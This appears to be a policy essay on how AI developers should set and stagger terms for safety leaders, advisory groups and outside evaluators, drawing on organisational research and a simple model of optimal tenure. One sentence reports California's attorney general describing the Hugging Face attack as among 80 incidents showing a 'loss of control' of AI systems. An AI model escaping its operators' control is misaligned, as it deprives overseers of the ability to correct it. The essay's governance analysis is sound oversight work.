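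Hannan and Freeman argue that customers, investors and regulators prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. To do so, an organisation has to work in much the same way from one day to the next, so it standardises its routines and comes to treat its goals and rules as settled. The same habits make it resist change. Hannan and Freeman therefore see inertia as a by-product of success rather than a sign of bad management.

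Kelly and Amburgey (1991) drew the theory as a diagram of causes and effects. In it, standardised routines and settled rules make a structure easier to reproduce, which increases inertia. Age and size also increase inertia. Inertia makes an organisation less likely to attempt a change to its core. Attempting such a change makes the organisation more likely to fail, because the old routines stop working before the new ones are reliable.

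Hannan and Freeman used "core" to mean an organisation's stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and strategy for reaching customers. Appointing a new head of safety changes none of these, but giving that person the power to stop a release would change the forms of authority. The theory therefore predicts much more resistance to granting that power than to making the appointment.

An organisation can revise its rules often and still be inert if its surroundings change faster. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* (2014) defines inertia more precisely as a decline, with age, in the maximum speed at which an organisation can change its structure. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its scaling policy to version 3.4 in under five months, which is quick by most standards. Whether it was quick enough depends on how much the risks from its models changed in that time, which the number of revisions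 doesn't measure.

The theory's predictions for AI developers conflict. The companies should be flexible because they are young, but less so because they have grown quickly. Fast release cycles may also reduce their flexibility, since a team that repeats the same launch process every few months soon has a well-practised routine.

### Chief executives who stay while their market changes

Danny Miller's *Stale in the Saddle* (1991) found that companies with long-serving chief executives were less likely to have strategies and structures that suited the conditions they faced. Companies with a poor fit also tended to have worse financial results. The link between long tenure and poor fit was stronger in uncertain conditions and where a few people owned much of the company.

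These are correlations, so they can't prove that long service caused the mismatch. But the most obvious bias would make long service look beneficial, because boards tend to dismiss unsuccessful chief executives early and keep the better ones. This may explain why *Performance over the CEO Lifecycle* found that companies whose chief executives stayed longer performed better overall.

Henderson, Miller and Hambrick (2006), in *How quickly do CEOs become obsolete?*, compared chief executives in two industries. They argued that chief executives arrive with a fairly fixed view of the business and have limited opportunities to learn a new one. In branded foods, a stable industry, performance generally improved with the chief executive's time in office and declined only after very long tenures. In the much faster-changing computer industry, performance was best when a chief executive started and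 declined over the tenure.

The AI industry is closer to the computer industry than to the food industry, but this evidence applies more to the heads of AI companies than to their safety leaders, because it concerns people who set a company's strategy and measures financial performance rather than safety. At OpenAI, the safety posts have changed hands about once a year. Sam Altman, who makes the final decision on releases, was already chief executive when the first of those posts began. If outdated assumptions are a problem there, replacing the head of safety more often would leave the most influential assumptions in place. The board could instead ask people who did not help set the company's strategy to test the assumptions behind it.

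### When turnover damages performance

Schools in Brazil provide some of the clearest evidence that turnover can do harm. Municipal governments run about two-thirds of the country's primary schools, and the mayor's office can appoint many of the headmasters and hire some of the teachers. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with others where it narrowly won. Chance nearly decides such close elections, so the two groups should have been similar in other ways. Comparing all municipalities would have been misleading, because voters may remove a party whose schools are already getting worse.

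A year after the election, test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower where a new party had taken office. In their 2018 working paper, Akhtari and colleagues put this drop at about a third of the gain from successful measures such as smaller classes. The share of headmasters replaced rose by 28 percentage points, and the share of teachers replaced rose by 11.

The researchers also examined schools outside the mayor's control in the same municipalities. Neither staff turnover nor test scores changed there, so a local recession or a rise in crime is unlikely to have caused the harm. This also suggests that a new mayor did harm only where the change led to staff turnover.

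Lack of money does not explain the result either, because total municipal spending did not fall and education's share of the budget briefly rose. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but these differences accounted for only part of the fall in scores. Staff in these schools also reported less training, fewer meetings and less collaboration, so the disruption itself probably contributed to the fall. A later replication by other researchers, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, also found a negative effect.

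The result matches the short-term decline in March's model, where newcomers lower average knowledge. A measurement after one year would miss any later improvement from their new ideas. Brazilian mayors may also have chosen some staff for their loyalty, which would make those newcomers less useful than March's random ones. For a government AI institute, the closest parallel is a new minister who replaces the testers as well as the director. Rules that protect technical staff from dismissal would limit the damage, as they would in a school.

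Well-established procedures can also protect performance. Ton and Huckman's *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008) used 48 months of data from the US stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But higher turnover had no negative effect in stores whose managers enforced standard procedures.

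*Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) found that, across 30 divisions of one public agency, performance on tasks with detailed rules was best at moderate turnover and worse when turnover was very low or very high. This resembles March's result for organisations whose members adopt the code quickly, although the divisions may have differed in ways other than turnover.

Even in retail, measuring only the weeks when a post is empty would miss part of the cost of turnover. *How Costly is Turnover?* (Kuhn and Yu, 2019) tracked small sales teams daily. Productivity was already lower after a worker gave notice, and it was lower again when her replacement started.

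Judging an AI model is very different from shop work, and Ton and Huckman limited their advice to settings where performance depends on repeating known tasks. Running a standard set of biological tests fits that description reasonably well, but deciding whether an unfamiliar behaviour is dangerous doesn't. Written procedures should therefore protect a developer's testing from turnover better than they protect its judgement.

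These findings show that strict routines let an organisation lose people without losing much performance, but in Hannan and Freeman's theory the same routines make it hard to change. A developer that is barely affected by the departure of its head of safety may have excellent procedures, or it may never have given the post much influence. In either case, the next head will find it difficult to do things differently.

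### Changing the leader without changing the organisation

A new leader brings different knowledge and judgement to a post, but her ability to act on them depends on the release schedule, the safety budget, the reporting line and the rules for approving a model. If other people control all of these and keep them fixed, she can improve the advice but may not be able to change how the organisation uses it.

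A hypothetical developer allows five working days between finishing a model and releasing it, but a full set of safety tests takes 15. Its head of safety could add testers and computers, delay the release or run fewer tests. If one executive controls the budget and another the release date, the only option she can choose herself is to run fewer tests. Her successor would face the same shortage of time and would probably make the same choice.

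This doesn't excuse everything she does. If she tells the executives which tests are missing and they release the model anyway, the failure is theirs. But if she certifies the incomplete testing as complete, she has failed too, even though she didn't set the schedule. The evidence in the table can help an outside assessor or a board distinguish the two kinds of failure.

| What to check | Suggests a failure of the leader | Suggests a failure of the organisation |
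|---|---|---|
| Earlier holders of the post | The problem began after she arrived | Predecessors with different views had the same problem |
| Her requests | She never asked for the time, staff or authority she needed | She asked in writing, and executives refused |
| Teams she does not run | Similar teams with similar resources do well | Similar teams have the same problem |
| Results under her successor | The problem ends while budget and schedule stay the same | The problem continues until budget or schedule changes |

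The comparison with other teams uses the same logic as the Brazilian study, which used schools outside the mayor's control to separate the effect of municipal staffing from everything else happening in the area. If a developer's biological and cyber testing both run late under different leaders with the same release date, the date is a more likely cause than either leader. If only the biological tests are late, the assessor should first check whether they simply take longer.

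Companies often replace a leader after something has gone badly wrong. Serious incidents are rare, so the next few months will probably be quieter whoever is in charge, and that quiet is weak evidence that the successor has improved anything. A better sign is a change in work that happens at every release, such as how many planned tests the team finished or how often it reported a problem that delayed a launch.

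Boards and regulators can ask for a leader's written requests and the replies, but the public seldom sees them. The public can usually see release dates and published test results, and sometimes reporting lines. A developer could make its safety leaders much easier to judge by publishing, for each release, how many days of testing the safety team requested and how many it received. It could also publish how much the team received of any resources it was promised, such as the fifth of OpenAI's computing power pledged to the company's Superalignment team.

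A new director alone might not get the American testing centre to publish safety research again. Unless the centre's small budget and the White House's growing control also changed, the director would have to overcome both.

Frequent changes of leader can also hide that nothing else has changed. Each appointment gives critics a reason to wait, because it seems unfair to judge someone who has just arrived. If each head of safety stays for a year and nobody assesses her work for the first six months, the organisation avoids assessment half the time. Her successor can then truthfully say that earlier failures happened before she joined. To prevent this, a board can keep a single list of the post's unresolved problems, with the date each first appeared, and pass it from each holder to the next.

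Short tenures also limit what a leader can be expected to change. In a company that sets budgets once a year, a leader who starts at a random time waits six months on average for the next budget. If she stays for 12 months, roughly the average for the OpenAI tenures with known dates, she works about half that time under a budget somebody else negotiated. A board evaluating her should either let her change the budget and the testing schedule early or judge her mainly on the quality of her advice.

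## Setting term lengths and staggering them

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members serve one-year terms, is the clearest example of an AI developer setting fixed terms for the people who judge its models.

### One-year terms at OpenAI

Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the chief executive appointed the group's members to one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The April 2025 version keeps the one-year term and lets OpenAI's leadership reappoint members. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the design balances "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives".

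The framework doesn't limit how often a member can return or how many can leave at once, so leadership could keep the same people for ten years or replace the whole group in a day.

The rules for the chair are looser still. OpenAI expects the role to rotate but doesn't set a term length, even though the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. The spokesperson, however, described a rotating leadership with one-year terms. If so, Sandhini Agarwal, who became chair in about February 2025, should have handed over the role about five months before she left OpenAI in July 2026. It is unclear whether she did, or who has chaired the group since she left.

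OpenAI may soon change these rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming. Much of the existing text dates from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version, and no post from early October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced a replacement.

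The group still existed on 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. But OpenAI wrote there only that it "may" review its determinations with the group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every covered deployment. The wording could be loose, or the group could now be reviewing fewer cases. If its role is shrinking, the length of its members' terms matters less.

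A one-year term has two weaknesses for this kind of work. The first is that members leave too soon. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, and the group examines any proposed changes, so a member who serves a single year takes part in about one review and leaves before anyone can tell whether the changes worked. Reappointment solves that problem but worsens the second, which is that members depend on executives they may have to oppose. A member who opposes a release in her tenth month, for example, needs the same executives to reappoint her two months later.

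### Terms in other fields

The best-known limit is in auditing, where the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allows the partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it to serve for at most five years in a row. Securities and Exchange Commission rules then require both to stay away from that client for another five years. The long absence matters because a partner who can return soon, as in China, has less reason to fear what a successor will find.

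The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they work beside the plant's staff every day. Its long-standing policy is to move them after seven years at most, to protect their objectivity. A shorter limit would protect it more, but inspectors need years to understand a plant, and each move may uproot an inspector's family.

Audit partners and resident inspectors can take their skills to another client or plant. Directing the US Navy's reactor programme is more like being a developer's head of preparedness, because there is only one such post and few people could fill it. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan set the director's term at eight years by executive order, and allowed the secretaries of energy and the navy to shorten or extend it. Admiral Hyman Rickover had just left after running the programme for more than three decades. Eight years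 was much shorter than his tenure, but still long enough for a director to face the consequences of early decisions about reactors that serve for decades.

An AI model may be out of date within a year, which weakens the case for an eight-year term. A head of preparedness could face the consequences of her early decisions long before such a term ended. But she also needs time to recruit a team and earn enough respect to resist pressure, and that takes just as long when models change quickly.

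Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, serving more than nine years on a board is one of the circumstances likely to impair a non-executive director's independence. The director may stay on the board, and the company may still treat her as independent if it explains why. Nine years is reasonable even though auditors get only five, because a director attends a limited number of meetings each year, so she learns about the company slowly and probably grows close to its managers slowly too. OpenAI's board committee is in a similar position.

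Regulators chose these limits by judgement. The American audit studies found no decline in quality over five years, but they couldn't test whether quality would have declined in a sixth or seventh year. The limits do tend to be longer where the overseer is harder to replace or has less daily contact with the people she oversees.

### A model of the best term length

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. It is an illustration with assumed numbers, not a finding about any real post.

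Suppose that a safety leader who has served for *t* years does useful work at a rate of *V*(1 − e^(−*t*/*a*)) per year. She starts at zero and approaches her full rate, *V*, as she learns, reaching about 63% of it after *a* years. Staleness, meaning outdated assumptions and growing reluctance to question her own decisions, reduces her rate by *c* × *t*. Each change of leader also reduces the total useful work by a fixed amount, *K*, because of the search, the handover and delayed work.

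Adding these up over a term of *T* years and dividing by *T* gives the average value per year:

*V* − [*aV*(1 − e^(−*T*/*a*)) + *K*] ÷ *T* − *cT* ÷ 2

When the term is several times longer than *a*, the exponential is close to zero. Each change then costs *aV* + *K* in total, the value lost while the newcomer learns plus the fixed cost. A longer term spreads this cost over more years but adds staleness. Extending the term stops being worthwhile when (*aV* + *K*) ÷ *T*² equals *c* ÷ 2, so the best term is close to:

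*T* = √(2(*aV* + *K*) ÷ *c*)

For the basic case, let *V* be 1, so every result is a share of what a fully informed leader would contribute. Let *a* be 0.5, so a new leader reaches 63% of her full value in six months. Let *K* be 0.25, or three months of full-value work, and *c* be 0.1. The best term is then about 3.9 years.

The table shows the average value per year in this case and two others, one where knowledge becomes outdated four times as fast and one where the fixed cost of a change is three times as high.

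| Years served | Basic case | Faster staleness (*c* = 0.4) | Costlier changes (*K* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.51 | −0.69 | 0.44 |
| Best length | About 3.9 years | About 1.9 years | About 5 years |

In the basic case, a leader who serves one year provides less than half the average value of one who serves for the best length. Terms of three to five years are almost equally good, so an organisation doesn't have to find the exact number.

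How fast a leader's knowledge goes stale matters more. Four years is the best whole-year term in the basic case, but a four-year term is nearly worthless if knowledge goes stale four times as fast. If the two rates seem equally likely, the best term is between two and three years. This is a reason to appoint a safety leader for two or three years at first and extend the term only after checking how well her judgement has kept up.

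AI developers may face both problems, since their models change quickly and few people could take over. With *c* at 0.4 and *K* at 0.75, the best term is about 2.5 years, but even that term gives an average value of roughly zero. Lowering *K* back to 0.25 raises the best average value to 0.23. In that situation, the organisation gains far more from reducing the loss from each change than from adjusting the term length.

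In the model, *T* is the time a person actually serves, not the length of their formal term. For a member of OpenAI's advisory group who serves three one-year terms, *T* is three years. The model can therefore support a case against replacing most people after one year, but not against one-year terms themselves.

The model also leaves out how people behave when they expect a successor. The Argentine loan officers gave more honest ratings as rotation approached, so staleness doesn't always rise steadily. The model also treats all successors as equally capable and independent. If a chief executive would replace a critic with a friend, the harm from a change is greater than *K*.

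Better estimates would require data that developers could collect but probably don't. To estimate *a*, a developer could give new reviewers past cases with known answers and see how long they take to match experienced colleagues. To estimate *c*, it could plant known faults in the evidence for a release, then compare how often long-serving reviewers and equally skilled newcomers to the company find them. Records of vacancies, handover hours and early mistakes would help estimate *K*. No single developer has had enough heads of safety for reliable estimates, but developers have more reviewers than heads and could pool their results. These methods would not measure judgements about acceptable risk, which often have no right answer.

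### Staggering a group

Staggered terms let a group replace its members regularly without losing most of its experience at once. Suppose an advisory group has six seats with three-year terms, and two seats change each year. Just after a change, two members are new, two have served for one year and two for two years. Their average experience is one year, and it rises to two years before the next pair leaves. If all six terms ended together, average experience would fall to zero every three years.

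The group's long-run average experience is 1.5 years under both arrangements, but staggering avoids periods when a group of newcomers might have to judge a dangerous model. It also always leaves the group with four people who took part in last year's decisions and can explain them.

More generally, if a group divides its seats into *n* equal batches that change at regular intervals, average experience just after a change is:

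*T*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*

Staggering can't make up for very short terms. With one-year terms and half the seats changing every six months, members' average experience falls to three months after each change. Changing one of six seats every two months raises that low point to five months, but the group would then almost always have a new member. OpenAI's advisory group could avoid this turnover by reappointing most of its members, though its continuity would then depend on the executives whose plans it reviews.

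To start a staggered system, the organisation has to give its first members unequal terms. In the six-seat group, two would serve for one year, two for two years and two for three. The organisation should draw lots for the short terms, since an executive who assigned them could give the shortest to the people she least wanted to keep. If a member leaves early, her replacement should serve only the rest of her term. Otherwise each resignation shifts an end date, and after several resignations most terms could end in the same year.

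Fixed terms can end close together by accident. The four directors on OpenAI's board committee in September 2024 had all joined it since May of that year. If each served the same fixed term from the date they joined, all four would leave within about four months of one another. A board setting terms for such a committee could extend two of them by a year or more before the first one expired.

Staggering also slows anyone who wants to take control of a group. If a new chief executive appoints two of the six members each year, her appointees become a majority only after the second round, one to two years after she arrives. With one-year terms, she could replace everyone within a year. But staggering also delays a chief executive who has good reasons to replace a complacent group, so it is most useful when the organisation trusts the current members.

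Staggering can also help keep different posts from changing hands at the same time, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI lost both Agarwal and its head of safety systems. Fixed terms can't prevent people from resigning together, but a company can avoid scheduling a change of advisory chair in the same quarter that it expects a new head of safety systems. It can also postpone a planned change if an unplanned one has just happened.

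### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators of AI models currently have the opposite problem from long-serving audit partners, because their visits are too short for them to become very familiar with a lab. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, two staff from the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to analyse that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'.

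In November OpenAI signed agreements for longer assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models for safety problems. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo would work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first assessment would last six weeks, with a second of about eight weeks planned for early 2027.

The formula for learning gives a rough idea of whether this is enough time. If an evaluator takes a month to reach 63% of her full value, she loses about a quarter of her potential work to learning over four months, and more than half over six weeks. A narrow task reduces the loss because she has less to learn. For example, Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended after training, rather than the company's safety work as a whole. If the same people return in 2027,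 they will keep much of what they learned the first time.

OpenAI and Transluce have said they intend to carry out a second assessment, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions, but they have not committed to it. This gives Transluce a reason to avoid upsetting OpenAI in its first report. Committing to both assessments at the outset would remove that pressure, as a fixed term would for a safety leader whom executives could otherwise decline to reappoint.

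Rotation can even weaken an evaluator if the developer controls who comes next. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment teams. Every scheduled change of evaluator would then give the company another chance to reject someone. The evaluation organisation should therefore choose its own replacements, and the developer should have to give a specific reason for refusing one, such as a security risk or a conflict of interest.

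The American audit rule is a good starting point for AI evaluators because it replaces the person but keeps the firm. An evaluation organisation could change the lead evaluator after two or three major assessments of the same developer and keep the rest of the team. Counting assessments makes more sense than counting years because the medical-device investigators' findings became less reliable with repeat visits. An AI developer may also release several major models in a year.

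Replacing the lead evaluator does not remove a conflict of interest shared by her whole organisation. Thezvi relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If an evaluation organisation were still discussing a sale to the developer, everyone it sent would have the same conflict. The remedy would then be to use a different organisation, even though its staff would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

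Overseers have a conflict of interest if they might later work for the organisation they oversee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period generally makes a person wait before moving between an overseer and the organisation it oversees. Rotation is still needed alongside it, because an evaluator who never intends to work for OpenAI may still become too familiar with its staff.

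A promise of independent assessment leaves open how long one assessor may serve. OpenAI presented its new agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor that starts out independent can become less so over five assessments. Lawmakers who want a rotation rule for AI audits would have to decide whether it applies to the organisation or only to the lead evaluator, whether to count years or assessments, and how long a former lead must stay away before returning.

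Requiring frequent changes of evaluator would be premature now, because few groups can do this work and their access is still limited. Thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator that stayed longer would have a better chance of noticing when the company dropped a practice or commitment.

### Choosing terms for each post

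Reviewers of a safety case should change more often than the people who build and run the tests. A reviewer mainly contributes a fresh judgement on somebody else's work, and she can read the technical team's records. A technical head needs to know why a test gives strange results, which engineers to ask and what the team has already tried, and much of that is hard to write down.

The term lengths in the next table are judgements based on the model and on evidence from other fields. They are starting points for a developer with no data of its own.

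| Post | Suggested length of service | How to change the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory group member | Two or three years | Stagger the terms; don't renew them immediately |
| Advisory group chair | Two years, after at least one year as a member | Rotate on a published date |
| Lead outside evaluator | Two or three major assessments | Replace the lead and keep most of the team |
| Technical head, such as head of preparedness | About four years, with a full review after two | Don't rotate automatically |
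| Board committee member | Three-year terms, up to nine years in total | Stagger the terms |

Members and chairs of an advisory group should not depend on the executives for reappointment, so a single term of two or three years suits them better than a series of one-year terms. A single term means good members have to leave, but they could return after a few years away, as audit partners can.

A chair needs some experience of the group before she leads it. After a year as a member, she will know the recent cases and can start judging new ones without a long period of learning. A two-year term as chair would take her through at least one full cycle of changing the framework and seeing the results.

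The suggested term for technical heads would mostly mean keeping them longer. The five dated OpenAI tenures averaged just over 12 months, far below the best length in any of the model's three cases. A head of preparedness could still resign during a four-year term, but the company couldn't move her to another project after seven months, as it did with Aleksander Madry, unless she agreed or the company had a reason that it had set out in advance.

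The review after two years is there in case her knowledge goes stale quickly. Someone outside her reporting line should do it, perhaps by re-examining a few of her past decisions. If only executives did it, it would become another reappointment decision and put the same pressure on her to be agreeable.

Even a successful technical head should have a term limit, since the people around her may stop questioning her judgement. The limit can be flexible if reviewers and outside evaluators rotate on schedule, because the newcomers bring new opinions. It should be firmer at a small developer where the same person builds the tests, reviews the results and advises on the release.

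### Ending a term early or extending it

A fixed term will sometimes end in the middle of a release decision, because these decisions can take weeks. In early August 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its Astra model might have reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber risk. It gathered more evidence and confirmed the finding on 1 September. If the advisory group's chair had been due to change in mid-August, her successor would have taken over an unfinished assessment of the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

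Whoever chairs the group when it receives the first full report on a model should stay responsible for that model until the group records its recommendation. The successor should take over everything else on the planned date and attend the remaining meetings about the model. Executives then couldn't get a different chair for a model by delaying its release for a few weeks. They could still delay the first report, so the group should set the date for that itself.

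Emergencies justify a similar extension. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can ask the advisory group to consider an urgent risk on a fast track, and the chair then coordinates the immediate response with leadership, so replacing the chair that week would be unwise. But an extension for every emergency could keep the same person in the post indefinitely. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. OpenAI may dispute that number, but even a tenth as many would create repeated reasons to postpone a handover.

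Any extension should therefore have a maximum length, such as 60 days, and apply only once per term. Sixty days would have covered the period between the first disclosure about Astra and the final finding. The board's safety committee should approve the extension, rather than the chief executive or the person whose term is ending, because both of them may have a stake in the timing.

An incident may also call the safety leader's own earlier approval into question. She should then step aside from the investigation but usually stay in her post, since the investigators need her knowledge and nobody yet knows whether she made a mistake. If her term is about to end, the organisation should let it end on time and require her to remain available for questions, because an extension would leave her in charge of the staff the investigators need to interview.

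A term should end early if the holder can no longer do the job or takes on a conflict of interest too broad for recusal to solve. A reviewer with a financial interest in one outside supplier can sit out the decisions that involve that supplier. But a chair who has accepted a job at a competing developer should leave at once, because almost everything the group discusses would be useful to her next employer.

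## Choosing a successor and covering a vacancy

When a safety leader's term ends, whether on a planned date or by resignation, somebody has to choose a successor, and somebody has to do the job until the successor starts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro would be head of preparedness and called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere", according to Mint. The praise may be accurate, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing who else applied, and Altman also has the final say on the releases that Scandinaro was hired to assess.

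### Who chooses and who must consent

A chief executive has sensible reasons to want to choose the next safety leader. She knows what the job involves, will work with that person every week, and is more likely to listen to someone she picked. The risk is that she picks someone agreeable. She could do this in good faith, because if two candidates seem equally able, she may find the one who shares her view of acceptable risk more convincing.

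A board committee that makes the appointment itself avoids this bias but knows less about the candidates. Its members meet only occasionally and may depend on executives for the shortlist. The people who control resources may also not support the committee's choice. Around the time of Scandinaro's appointment, OpenAI researchers increasingly had to compete for computing credits and executive approval, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. A safety leader the executives did not want could often fail to get either.

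Under a third arrangement, the chief executive proposes a candidate and the appointment needs the committee's consent. This rules out the worst choice but leaves the chief executive with most of the influence. Suppose five equally able candidates would object to one, two, three, four and five of the next ten releases, respectively. A chief executive who wants few objections proposes the first candidate, and if the committee rejects that candidate, she proposes the second. To get the fourth, the committee would have to refuse three qualified people in a row, which few committees would do. The committee gains more influence if it interviews a shortlist before she names her favourite.

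Requiring consent can also leave posts empty. The US Senate must approve the president's choices for most senior government jobs, and President Joe Biden had filled only 350 of 799 key posts after 16 months in office (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*). Presidents respond by relying on acting officials. A committee of five directors can vote within a week, so an AI developer should not face delays that long. But a chief executive who expects the committee to reject her candidate could likewise leave an acting leader in the post.

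A trust, rather than a board committee, could consent to the appointment. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they would have less reason than its executives to prefer a lenient Responsible Scaling Officer. But they are further from the technical work, and once they had approved an officer, they might hesitate to admit they had chosen poorly.

Anyone who can block an appointment in practice should do so before the announcement. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the US testing centre and dropped him within days, reportedly because the White House objected. If the White House had held a formal right to consent, its objection would have emerged while Burns was still one of several candidates.

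### What the post requires

Whoever chooses the successor should write down the job's requirements before considering candidates. Otherwise they can easily decide that the job requires whatever strengths their favourite candidate has.

OpenAI published its requirements for the preparedness post when it advertised the job in December 2025, offering base pay of up to $555,000 plus equity. Scandinaro, who got the job, had worked at Anthropic for about nine months. Before that, Mint reported, he spent more than two and a half years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic training data for Gemini models, and he had also worked at Palantir, Unity Technologies and Everyday Robots. Calling him a "safety veteran" is generous, but the post may have needed someone who could run a large technical operation more than a career safety researcher. A company can settle doubts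 about an appointment by stating which requirements are essential and how the person it chose meets them.

Someone in an advisory post who reviews other people's tests must be able to find the weak point in an argument and tell a senior executive about it. Interviewers can test for this by giving every candidate the same past safety report, which has a known flaw, and asking whether they would approve the release it covers.

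### Promoting, recruiting and rehiring

People promoted from within usually perform better at first than outside hires. Matthew Bidwell's *Paying More to Get Less* (2011) compared staff promoted at a US investment bank with people hired from outside into similar jobs. The outside hires had more experience and education, and their initial pay was about 18% higher. Yet they performed worse for the first two years and were more likely to resign or lose their jobs.

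The OpenAI safety tenures with known dates averaged just over 12 months, so if outside hires there also needed two years to catch up, a typical one would leave before doing so. A developer that recruits outsiders should expect to keep them longer than OpenAI has.

Outsiders can do better when an organisation needs to change. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2004) found that operating performance at large US companies improved more when the new chief executive was an outsider. Boards are more likely to look outside when a company is in trouble, so the result is weak evidence about replacing a successful leader at a healthy company. Both studies also measure commercial or individual performance, so they can't show whether an insider or an outsider would be better at refusing a release.

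OpenAI recruited Scandinaro from a competitor, but in July 2026 it chose an insider, Saachi Jain, as interim head of safety systems. She had led safety teams at the company, according to a Wired report relayed by Engadget, so she already knew the staff and the tests. The company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. An insider is well placed to give it that role, but she also owes her career to the executives she would have to oppose.

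A former leader can also come back. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's first head of preparedness, left the company in May 2026 and announced his return in October. He said his time away had turned out to be more like a sabbatical. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had asked him to come back and work on how the pace of AI progress should affect the company's strategy.

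A rehired employee skips most of the learning a newcomer needs, and a few months elsewhere may loosen old loyalties. But Madry had not led preparedness since mid-2024, so his knowledge of that work was more than two years old. Executives also invited him back, and they are unlikely to do that for a former colleague who left as a critic. His return added an experienced adviser but did not fill any of the formal safety posts.

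The state of the organisation is a better guide to choosing between an insider and an outsider than a general preference for either. If the testing is sound and the last leader simply left, promoting an insider protects what works. If several leaders in a row have missed the same problem, people who trained under them may all miss it too, and an outsider is worth the slow start. An outsider is a safer choice with an experienced internal deputy who can explain why things are done as they are.

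### Conflicts of interest

Equity is the easiest conflict of interest to measure. A safety leader with $4 million of shares in her employer loses $80,000 if a delayed launch lowers the share price by 2%. The shares could also make her more careful, since a disaster would cost her far more. But a disaster may never happen, while the loss from a delay is nearly certain and comes soon. Shares in a competing developer would instead tempt her to find fault with the launch.

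Past employment affects judgement less predictably. A former employee may trust old colleagues too much, or may have left angry. If she helped design the developer's tests, she also has a stake in the tests being judged good enough.

Expected future employment is the hardest conflict of interest to detect, because there may be no offer to disclose. It can make overseers either more lenient or stricter. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit-rating analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, through 284 civil cases. Their results mostly suggested that lawyers hoping to join private law firms enforced the rules more aggressively, probably to show their skill, though there were some signs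 of leniency among those based in Washington.

The difference may come from what the future employer wants. The analysts were judging companies that might hire them, and those companies wanted good ratings, while the law firms wanted capable lawyers. Like the analysts, a government tester who hopes to join a developer is judging a possible employer. But developers also need people who can find dangerous flaws, so a reputation for severity might help her. She would be most tempted to go easy on a finding that could delay a launch.

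Each remedy has a cost:

- **Recusal** works only when the conflict covers a small part of the job, so it suits an adviser such as Paul Christiano better than a director.
- **Divestment**, or selling the shares, removes the financial interest completely. Shares in a private company are hard to sell at will, however, and employees may have to wait for an event such as the buyback of nearly $7 billion that ETV Bharat reported at OpenAI in August 2026. An overseer may also refuse to give up shares that she expects to rise.
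- **Waiting periods** weaken old ties and make a future job less tempting. They also make knowledge stale, because someone who has spent two years away from a developer has missed several generations of models.

These remedies quickly shrink a small field of candidates. Suppose 30 people could run a government testing centre, and 24 have worked for a developer, 12 of them within the past two years. A two-year waiting period removes those 12. If half of the remaining former employees refuse to sell their shares, another six drop out. That leaves 12 candidates, half of whom have never worked for a developer, compared with a fifth at the start. The field is now more independent but less familiar with how developers work.

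Recruiting overseers from developers can help because much of the knowledge they need is not public. A former employee knows which tests engineers consider easy to pass, what a hurried launch looks like from inside, and which records to ask for. However, these recruits may still be loyal to their former employers, and they may hold assumptions that people from different developers share.

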